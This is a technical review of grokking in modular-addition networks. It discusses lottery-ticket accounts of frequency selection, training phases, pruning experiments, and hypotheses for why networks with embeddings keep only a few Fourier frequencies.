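In the post's lottery-ticket account, a random network already contains weak, partial versions of many circuits, and training strengthens the ones that happen to reduce the loss slightly. In the random-walk account, the weights move randomly until they form a half-working circuit, which the gradient then completes.

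Nanda also considers an evolutionary explanation, in which each part is useful on its own before the next one appears. He rejects this as a full explanation because a network learned to continue repeated stretches of otherwise random symbols, a task where knowing the previous symbol doesn't help until the second head exists. He also thinks a random walk is unlikely to find something as complicated as an induction circuit. He predicts that the lottery-ticket explanation accounts for most of what happens, with some contribution from the others.

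The growth equations for one-hot networks fit this prediction, but they leave out the embedding and attention of the transformer that Nanda studied.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues tracked the main transformer with two measures based on its five final key frequencies. Restricted loss is the loss with only those frequencies kept in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those five frequencies from the logits. Memorized answers are spread over all the frequencies, so removing five has little effect on them. A rise in excluded loss therefore means the network has begun to rely on the circles.

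| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls with the training loss | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the training loss hardly changes while the network gradually replaces memorized answers with addition on circles. The total size of the weights falls during this phase, then falls more sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removes the rest of the memorized solution.

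This rules out one random-walk theory of grokking, in which a network moves randomly among weights that fit the training data until it reaches a set that generalizes. Such a network would make no steady progress before the jump in test accuracy, but the transformer made progress for about 8,000 epochs.

The phases don't show how the circuit began. A random walk might have produced only a rough first version of it during memorization, when neither measure shows any use of the final frequencies. The measures also can only be computed once the winning frequencies are known, so they can't show whether those frequencies stood out at the start.

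Favourable initial weights were also not enough by themselves. When Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit did not form.

### The replies in the comments

In a comment on Nanda and Lieberum's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the two accounts differ, since in both, growth accelerates once weak versions of all the parts exist. Nanda agreed that the accounts are hard to tell apart and that the evidence is fairly weak. He wrote that a ticket present at the start is difficult to distinguish from one the network finds by chance in the first 200 steps.

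Chance plays a smaller part in those 200 steps than the phrase "random walk" suggests. The main transformer trained on all its training pairs at every step, so the initial weights and the training sample determined its whole path, apart from rounding errors. The practical question is how easily anyone could predict the winning frequencies from the initial weights.

Nanda's favourite evidence for the lottery-ticket account is an animation by Eric Michaud. Michaud took the two main directions of a trained embedding, along which the numbers form a circle, and looked at the initial embedding along the same directions. The numbers already formed a rough circle before training.

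A short calculation shows what this picture can establish. Suppose that training only enlarges the wave a frequency already has in a random embedding, without changing its direction. If each number has d entries, then along that direction the wave makes up about

d / (d + p − 1)

of the initial embedding's squared size. With d = 128 and p = 113, this is 53%, enough for a rough circle. If training had built the wave in an unrelated direction, the share would be only about 1%. The animation is therefore good evidence that training enlarges waves that are already there.

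But the formula is the same for every frequency. A losing frequency would look about as circular along the direction of its own initial wave, so the picture doesn't show that the winning frequency had an advantage. To show that, we would need the same pictures for the losing ones.

The formula also gives a rounder initial circle when the embedding is wider. At p = 113, the share rises to 82% with 500 entries per number. The blog post *Some thoughts on Grokking* reports this effect and suggests that the network picks a good representation at initialization, then prunes away the noise. It also suggests that this "lottery ticket" is closer to a perfect circle in wider models. By the same calculation, the circles for the losing frequencies also become rounder.

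### Masks from networks that have generalized

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) applied the original procedure to modular addition. For p = 67, their perceptron had 48 ReLU neurons and a shared embedding with 500 entries per number. They counted (a, b) and (b, a) as one pair and trained on 40% of the resulting 2,211 pairs.

They trained the full network until it generalized, deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their initial values and trained again. Test accuracy now rose at nearly the same time as training accuracy, without most of the usual delay. The weights of this "grokked ticket" were visibly periodic by epoch 2,000, when the full network's weights still looked random. The full network's weights were clearly periodic by epoch 30,000. A one-layer transformer also generalized sooner when trained with a mask that removed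 some of its weights.

To separate this effect from faster learning in general, Minegishi and colleagues divided the time to reach 95% test accuracy by the time to reach 95% training accuracy. This ratio was lowest when they deleted 70% of the weights. Heavier pruning slowed memorization, so the ticket shortened the delay between memorization and generalization without speeding up learning in general. When they deleted 90%, the network failed to generalize.

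The epoch at which the mask was taken also mattered. Masks taken before epoch 25,000 did not lead to full generalization, and their results followed the full network's test accuracy at the time of pruning.

Two controls tested simpler explanations:

- Weight size. A ticket has fewer weights, so its total weight size is smaller. Minegishi and colleagues shrank all the initial weights of a full network to match the ticket's size, measured by either the sum of absolute values or the sum of squares. Both networks generalized much later than the ticket.
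- Sparsity. They pruned other networks equally heavily before training, either at random or with three established methods (GraSP, SNIP and SynFlow). The three methods did worse than no pruning, and sometimes worse than random pruning.

The researchers conclude that the ticket's advantage comes from its structure. Neither control keeps the mask while drawing new initial weights, the comparison Frankle and Carbin used to show that initial values matter. That comparison is important here because the masks are periodic. If a list of trained weights is a pure wave, a mask that keeps the largest 40% of them preserves about 70% of that wave's squared size, but only about 40% of the squared size of a wave at most other frequencies. The mask can therefore contain information about the finished solution, and might help even with new random weights.

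Minegishi and colleagues also found that a ticket made by deleting 81% of the network's weights generalized fully without weight decay. They argue that weight decay helps a network find a good structure and is not needed afterwards. They had to search for this pruning rate in steps of one percentage point, so it may not work for other networks.

The last experiment used an algorithm called edge-popup on a network that had memorized its training pairs. Edge-popup learns a score for each weight and keeps only the highest-scoring weights, without changing their values. The table shows average test accuracy.

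| Epoch | 600 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning only | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Pruning and weight decay | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

Pruning alone can turn a memorizing network into one that mostly generalizes, although ordinary training had done better by epoch 1,000. The experiment started from partly trained weights, so the useful subnetwork may not have existed at initialization.

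To understand frequency choice, it would be most useful to compare the winning frequencies of the full network with those of its ticket. Minegishi and colleagues measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, but we can't tell from this whether the two networks used the same ones.

### Three claims with one name

The word "ticket" can refer to a subnetwork, a frequency in the embedding or a frequency in one neuron, so the claim that the winning frequencies are lottery tickets can mean three different things.

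| Claim | Can we identify the ticket before training? | Has an intervention tested it? | What would refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subnetwork trains well alone because of its initial weights | Not so far, because the successful masks come from trained networks | Partly: Minegishi and colleagues retrained with masks, but their controls kept no mask with new weights | The same mask works equally well with new random weights |
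| A frequency survives because it starts strong in the embedding | We can measure its strength, but this predicts survival rates better than single runs | Yes: Ding and colleagues raised and lowered initial strengths | Changing the initial strength leaves the survival rate unchanged |
| A frequency takes over a neuron because it starts well aligned | Often, in small one-hot networks, if we also know its strength | Partly: He and colleagues varied alignment in simulations of a single frequency | The predicted winner still wins after we misalign it |

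A clean test of the alignment claim is to rotate the predicted winner's output phase by nearly half a turn. This changes no strengths in the neuron, but according to the equations it should make that frequency lose to a rival of similar strength.

The claims can also be true or false independently. For example, Minegishi and colleagues' masks might work only because of their structure, even though a strong start might still help a frequency survive.

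The strongest frequencies in the initial embedding do not always win. Ding and colleagues found that the same embedding could lead to different surviving frequencies, and that some nearly absent frequencies revived. At most, greater initial strength makes a frequency more likely to win.

The two 575-lab runs with the same seed are weaker evidence, because they disagreed about only one borderline frequency.

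None of this refutes the original lottery ticket hypothesis, under which a network can contain several tickets and training need not find a particular one. In another comment, Nanda points out that solutions with different frequencies lie far apart in weight space. A single randomly initialized network could contain usable starting points for many of these solutions. Calling the winning frequencies tickets after training explains little, because some frequencies have to win. The label is informative only if it comes with a way to predict the winning frequencies before training.

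## Why do some networks keep every frequency and others only a few?

The cause is still uncertain, but experiments have narrowed it down. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer to a one-hot network is enough to make it use only a few frequencies instead of all of them. Stronger weight decay also reduces the number of frequencies. One promising explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that weight decay penalizes extra frequencies in a network with three layers of weights but not in one with two.

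### Independent neurons would cover every frequency

The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has 512 hidden neurons, as does the replication by 575-lab. If each neuron drew one of the 56 frequencies at random, the expected number of unused frequencies would be

56 × (55/56)⁵¹² ≈ 0.006.

Counting only the 433 neurons with a clear dominant frequency raises this to about 0.02. The main transformer actually leaves 51 frequencies unused.

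The death of most neurons can't explain the gap. Independent draws would produce five frequencies only if about five neurons survived, and hundreds did.

If neurons settled on frequencies independently, a shared preference would have to be enormous to confine them to the same few. For 433 neurons to have an even chance of all avoiding the same 51 frequencies, each of the other five would have to be over 6,000 times as likely as each of the 51. Initial embeddings are far more even than that. In the networks of Ding and colleagues, the strongest frequency typically starts only 19% above the average in squared strength. Missing training pairs are not enough to explain the pattern either, because the one-hot networks of Li and colleagues trained on half the possible inputs and still used every frequency.

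One-hot networks with a single hidden layer behave as if their neurons were nearly independent. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) trained one with 2,048 neurons at p = 71 and measured how much the neurons' activations overlapped. Throughout training, the overlaps stayed close to those of unrelated neurons, with an error of at most 8%. In sparse networks, something must make the neurons depend on each other during training.

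### Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer

McCracken and colleagues made the most direct comparison, at moduli 59 to 66. Adding either a trainable embedding or more hidden layers reduced the frequencies a network used from all of them to a few. They attribute the small sets of frequencies in earlier work on transformers to the embedding, but they write that "we don't know why it occurs" about the change itself. They ask whether training proceeds very differently in the two kinds of network, or whether the networks with few frequencies learn something that researchers have overlooked.

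Perceptrons with and without an embedding can compute exactly the same functions, so the difference in how many frequencies they keep must come from how training changes the weights. Each number's embedding has 128 entries, more than the modulus, so the product of the embedding matrix and the hidden neurons' weights can equal any table of one-hot input weights. The effect of adding a second hidden layer is less informative because the layer also lets the network compute new functions.

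The difference doesn't show up in individual neurons. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also found that they are close to single-frequency waves with either kind of input. Attention and the choice of activation function don't seem to matter much. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the embeddings of a ReLU perceptron, a GELU perceptron and a transformer all became sparse, although the comparison used only one seed.

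### Embedding size and weight decay

Ding and colleagues varied the embedding size from 16 to 128 entries per number while keeping the modulus fixed. More frequencies survived in larger embeddings. They compare the entries to resources in an ecosystem, where more resources can support more species.

This analogy doesn't extend to the hidden layer, where McCracken and colleagues found that adding neurons reduced the average number of frequencies. In smaller embeddings, the frequencies also start out less equal in strength. With 16 random entries per number, their squared strengths typically differ from the average by 25%, compared with 9% for 128 entries. This may be why fewer frequencies survive in small embeddings. Each frequency also takes up two directions, so 16 entries can hold at most eight frequencies without overlap.

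When Ding and colleagues turned weight decay off, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize. As they increased the decay, gradually fewer survived. The embedding started with random numbers that contained every frequency at considerable strength, and without decay, nothing removed the ones the network didn't need. The survival of all the frequencies in that run therefore doesn't show that the network used them all to add numbers.

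Weight decay alone doesn't make a network keep only a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues' one-hot perceptrons kept every frequency, while their other perceptrons, trained with the same decay, kept only a few. Networks can also keep only a few without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues trained transformers with dropout instead, and these used five to nine of the 56 frequencies.

The form of regularization can change the result within one design. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) compares three versions of a network with 512 neurons and 48 available frequencies:

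| Training | Frequencies of the neurons |
|---|---|
| No penalty | no clear preference for any frequency |
| Strong weight decay | partial groups, mostly at a few low frequencies |
| Norm penalty | about 10 neurons at every frequency |

The norm penalty limits radial growth, in which a vector gets longer without changing direction. Both penalties limit size, but only one concentrated the neurons on a few frequencies. If the modulus is 97, which gives 48 frequencies, the preference for low frequencies is probably chance, because 97 is prime and relabelling makes all frequencies equivalent when the modulus is prime.

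### Changing the learning rule

Sager and colleagues changed how many frequencies a network depends on without changing its architecture. They used credit equalization, which makes the gradients of all first-layer neurons equally large. Their one-hot network at p = 31 then needed more of its strongest frequencies than it did with standard training.

They also ran the reverse test and removed frequencies from the input weights. The table shows the average test accuracy over five seeds.

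| Frequencies removed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, strongest | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Standard training, random | 94% | 83% | 62% | 44% | 27% | 13% |
| Credit equalization, strongest | 91% | 73% | 46% | 23% | 10% | 3% |
| Credit equalization, random | 94% | 87% | 71% | 50% | 32% | 16% |

Removing the four strongest frequencies reduced the standard network's accuracy by more than half, but the equalized network still got 73% of the answers right. Both networks depended more on their strongest frequencies than on randomly chosen ones, so equalization spread the computation across frequencies without making them equally important.

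Deep feedback control, a third learning rule, had a similar effect. It replaces the usual gradient with a signal from a controller that pushes the outputs towards their targets. The network trained this way needed 9.3 frequencies on average to recover 95% of its full test accuracy, compared with 6.7 for standard training.

Sager and colleagues attributed standard training's reliance on fewer neurons to the balance between gradient and weight decay. A neuron stays in use if its gradient is large compared with the decay of its weights. Standard training left about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer effectively in use, while credit equalization left about 254. Adjusting each neuron's decay without changing the gradients spread the work just as evenly. Equalizing the gradients had no such effect when the researchers also adjusted the decay to keep each neuron's original ratio of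 gradient to decay.

These last experiments measured how many neurons were in use, and the number of frequencies may not change in the same way. The main transformer of Nanda and colleagues has hundreds of active neurons but only five key frequencies. Repeating the removal test on the networks with adjusted decay would show whether they also depend on more frequencies. If they do, that would connect decay to the frequency count directly.

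### Penalizing frequencies directly

In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (2026), Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani explicitly trained for sparsity by penalizing the absolute sizes of the Fourier components in the embedding and unembedding. As in Lasso regression, this penalty tends to set small components to zero. With it, the models bypassed grokking and trained up to three times faster.

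The speedup suggests that part of the usual delay is the time a network takes to remove unneeded frequencies. It doesn't explain why networks become sparse without the penalty. Dalal and colleagues also trained models on several operations at once. Addition and subtraction shared the same frequencies, while addition and multiplication used different sets that overlapped in the same embedding entries. Applying the penalty to groups of entries separated the two sets.

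### Weight decay and the cost of a frequency

One hypothesis is that weight decay itself favours a few frequencies when the network has an embedding. The argument uses singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. Each frequency in the input weights takes up two of these directions.

1. The hidden neurons receive only the product of the embedding and the first layer's weights. If the two matrices stretch a direction by e and w, the product stretches it by s = ew.
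2. Weight decay charges (e² + w²)/2 for this direction. For a fixed s, the charge is lowest when e and w both equal √s, and it is then exactly s.
3. Added up over all directions, the lowest charge for the product is the sum of its singular values. In a one-hot network there is only one input matrix, and decay charges half the sum of their squares.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that the two forms of the penalty have matching local minima. They also show that the values of the two forms converge exponentially fast during training, in the limit of very small steps and if the weights stay bounded. They study attention, which multiplies pairs of matrices in the same way. In language and vision models, they found that weight decay substantially reduced the rank of these products.

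A small linear model shows the difference. With suitably scaled inputs and a decay of λ, a single matrix learns each singular value s of the data as s/(1 + λ). Two stacked matrices learn it as s − λ, or as zero if s is smaller than λ. For λ = 0.4, the results are:

| Singular value in the data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
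| Two stacked matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

This threshold alone doesn't explain why some networks keep only a few frequencies. The addition table contains every frequency at equal strength, so a fixed threshold would remove all of them or none. The explanation also has to include the output weights.

Suppose the neurons are ReLUs with aligned, evenly spread phases. The height A of one frequency's cosine in the logits is then proportional to the product of the stretch factors of all the matrices it passes through. A one-hot network with one hidden layer has two such matrices, and an embedding adds a third. For a given A, the lowest total charge is proportional to

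- A with two matrices
- A^(2/3) with three matrices.

With two matrices, ten small cosines incur the same weight penalty as one cosine ten times as high, but with three matrices they incur more than twice as much. In the three-matrix case, the penalty grows as K^(1/3) when a fixed total height is divided evenly among K frequencies.

But additional frequencies also increase the margin, so a network with more of them can reach the same margin with a smaller total height. The next table combines the two effects at p = 113, showing the penalty at a fixed margin relative to that of a network with all 56 frequencies at equal height.

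| Frequencies | Two matrices | Three matrices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 653 | 19.7 |
| 5 (those of the main transformer) | 2.09 | 0.73 |
| 56 | 1 | 1 |

With two matrices, the full set of frequencies needs the least total weight of the three options, as the maximum-margin theorem would suggest. With three matrices, the transformer's five frequencies need 27% less weight than the full set. A single frequency needs a lot of weight in both cases because its margin is so small.

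The calculation also applies when a second hidden layer adds a third matrix to a one-hot network, provided that each frequency passes through both hidden layers separately. It also fits the growth in the number of frequencies with the modulus p. A number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough to keep the margin steady, so the optimal number can't grow faster than log p.

The argument is still a hypothesis. It compares idealized networks with clean cosines, and training may not find the network with the smallest weight penalty. The advantage of a small set also depends on which frequencies it contains. A set of five with a margin per frequency below about 0.30 would have a larger weight penalty than the full set, though the transformer's set has a margin of 0.48. Weight decay also can't explain why transformers trained with dropout alone use few frequencies.

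### Does the penalty predict a single circle?

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) applies the singular-value penalty to modular addition and predicts one circle. It compares two arrangements of the output weight vectors for the p answers. One is a simplex, in which the vectors are all equally far apart and fill p − 1 dimensions. The other places them on one circle. At p = 97, the circle's cross-entropy loss is about 0.24 higher than the simplex's, but its singular values add up to 13.9 instead of 96.5. The circle therefore has the lower total loss when the penalty strength exceeds about 0.0029.

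In Fourier terms, the simplex contains all 48 frequencies at equal strength. The comparison is thus between one frequency and all of them, and it leaves out everything in between. The same formulas extend to five circles of equal size:

| Circles | Extra loss | Sum of singular values | Total at penalty strength 0.0029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 13.9 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 31.1 | 0.14 |
| 48 | 0 | 96.5 | 0.28 |

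Under this objective, five circles do better than either alternative, and stronger decay lowers the best number of circles, as in the experiments of Ding and colleagues. So the penalty can favour several frequencies, although the exact numbers don't apply to trained networks. At the output scale in this example, the correct answer gets a probability of only 2% to 3%.

Tan and colleagues report that their trained output weights occupied about two dimensions, which corresponds to one frequency. Most other networks with embeddings have at least three frequencies. Their theory assumes the two-dimensional result, so it doesn't explain it.

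Low rank in trained weights is weak support for the hypothesis. In Rangamani's recurrent network, the embedding and the input weights each had 12 significant directions. These two matrices are multiplied together with no activation function between them, so the penalty on singular values should apply. The matrix that carries the hidden state from one step to the next is not paired with another matrix in this way, and it had 32. But six frequencies need only 12 directions, whatever the reason the network uses six. The unembedding also had 12, although it is not paired with another matrix either. Rangamani leaves the cause of the sparsity to future work.

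### Neurons that share an embedding

A different explanation is that a strong frequency in the embedding helps every neuron that uses it. In a one-hot network, a neuron's input strength at a frequency grows according to that neuron's own weights. With an embedding, the input strength is a product e · rⱼ, where e is the frequency's strength in the embedding and rⱼ is how strongly neuron j reads it. If gⱼ is the growth rate that the neuron's input strength would have in a one-hot network, gradient flow gives

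rⱼ′ = e gⱼ and e′ = Σⱼ rⱼ gⱼ.

In the first equation, the more of a frequency the embedding contains, the faster every neuron learns to read it. In the second, the embedding strengthens a frequency faster if many neurons already read it. So when some neurons come to read one frequency more strongly than the rest, the other neurons do too. These equations are only a sketch, because they treat each strength as a single number and ignore its direction within the embedding.

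The feedback is essential because the initial leads are too small to decide the outcome alone. The strongest frequency in the embedding starts about 9% above the average in strength, or 19% when squared. Neurons receive the frequencies through random weights, so their input strengths vary by about half of the average. At first, the frequency each neuron responds to most strongly would depend mostly on its own random weights.

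The output layer can influence which frequencies the embedding keeps. Tan and colleagues point out that the gradient reaching the last hidden layer is always a combination of the output weight vectors. If those vectors cover only a few frequencies, the gradient sustains only those frequencies in the embedding, and weight decay removes the others. But a frequency missing from the embedding can still return as long as the later layers contain it, which may explain why Ding and colleagues saw nearly absent frequencies grow back.

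Several results fit this explanation. Raising a frequency's initial strength in the embedding made it survive more often. Larger embeddings, in which frequencies start with more even strengths, kept more of them. The sum in the second equation runs over all the neurons, so the embedding may change faster in a wider network. This could be why McCracken and colleagues found fewer frequencies as they added neurons, although optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients and could weaken the effect.

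A second hidden layer could create similar feedback, with the first hidden layer acting as the embedding. The learning-rule experiments are consistent with this. Sager and colleagues show that in a simplified linear model, each unit normally grows in proportion to its size, so early differences persist. With credit equalization, all units grow by the same amount and the differences fade.

Depth can also favour simple solutions without weight decay. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that deep linear networks can generalize on sparse or low-rank problems without explicit regularization, while shallow ones need it. If depth has a similar effect on frequencies, it would help explain the transformers that became sparse with dropout alone.

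### What happens as the error shrinks

Learning the first frequencies changes the network's remaining error, which affects the frequencies that are still weak. Tian analyses this in one-hot networks with squaring neurons and squared-error loss. Early on, each neuron moves independently towards a single frequency. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the gradient changes so that the remaining neurons can settle only on missing ones. Neurons with similar activations also push each other apart.

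Both effects fill gaps in the set of frequencies, so this theory predicts that the network will use every frequency. It helps explain the full sets in one-hot networks but not the small sets elsewhere. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) describes a way to check the repulsion in trained networks by comparing its predicted and measured directions for the 200 most similar pairs of neurons. The same measurement in a network with an embedding would show whether neurons with the same frequency also repel each other there.

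The choice of loss affects how many frequencies a network keeps. With squared error, each missing frequency leaves an error that only that frequency can correct. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the logits is about as large as the probability of a wrong answer. Once five frequencies have brought the loss down to 0.0000001, that gradient is roughly ten million times smaller than at the start. It then barely strengthens any frequency that is still weak, and weight decay removes that frequency.

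This account fits two earlier observations. The embedding's gradient faded early in the networks of Ding and colleagues, and in one 575-lab run, frequency 6 grew at first and then died out.

The shrinking error can't be the whole explanation, because one-hot networks with a single hidden layer also train with cross-entropy and still keep every frequency. In those networks, each frequency probably starts out strong in some neurons, so every frequency can grow before the error disappears. For the shrinking error to leave only a few frequencies, something else must make some frequencies grow much earlier than others, and a shared embedding could do this.

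Tian also proves that, in a simplified model, the Muon optimizer needs fewer neurons to cover all the features. Muon gives the different directions of a weight update equal size, which boosts the weaker ones. But Sager and colleagues found experimentally that networks trained with Muon relied on a subset of neurons about as much as those trained with Adam. They measured neurons in use rather than frequencies and combined Muon with weight decay, so the two results don't directly conflict.

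### Experiments that would separate the explanations

None of the three explanations accounts for every observation.

| Observation | Cost of extra frequencies | Shared embedding or layer | Shrinking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An embedding or second hidden layer reduces the count | Yes | Yes | Only if some frequencies grow earlier |
| The count grows roughly with log p | Yes | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
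| Stronger weight decay leaves fewer | Yes | No clear prediction | Yes |
| Larger embeddings keep more | No | Yes | No |
| Wider hidden layers keep fewer | No | Possibly | No |
| Transformers with dropout and no decay are still sparse | No | Yes | Partly |

They could also work together. Feedback through the embedding could give some frequencies an early lead. As the error shrank, it would no longer sustain the other frequencies, and weight decay would remove them.

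Freezing the embedding would not separate the first two explanations, because it removes both the feedback and the third decaying matrix. Ding and colleagues did freeze random embeddings, but they reported only the loss. Four other experiments would be more informative:

1. Keep the trainable embedding, but replace the decay on the embedding and the first layer with a penalty on the squares of their product. This charges the network as if it had one-hot inputs. If cost is the cause, all the frequencies should return. If sharing is the cause, the set should stay small.
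2. Train a one-hot network with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons and penalize the sum of the singular values of its input weights. The two predictions are now reversed. Cost predicts a few frequencies, and sharing predicts all of them.
3. Train a one-hot network of squaring neurons with ordinary weight decay. Each neuron's contribution is already a product of three weights, so the cost explanation predicts fewer frequencies even without an embedding. Morwani and colleagues used a cubic penalty in their experiment, which removes this effect.
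4. Train a network with an embedding on squared error. Every missing frequency then leaves an error that doesn't fade, so the set should grow if the shrinking error is what keeps it small.
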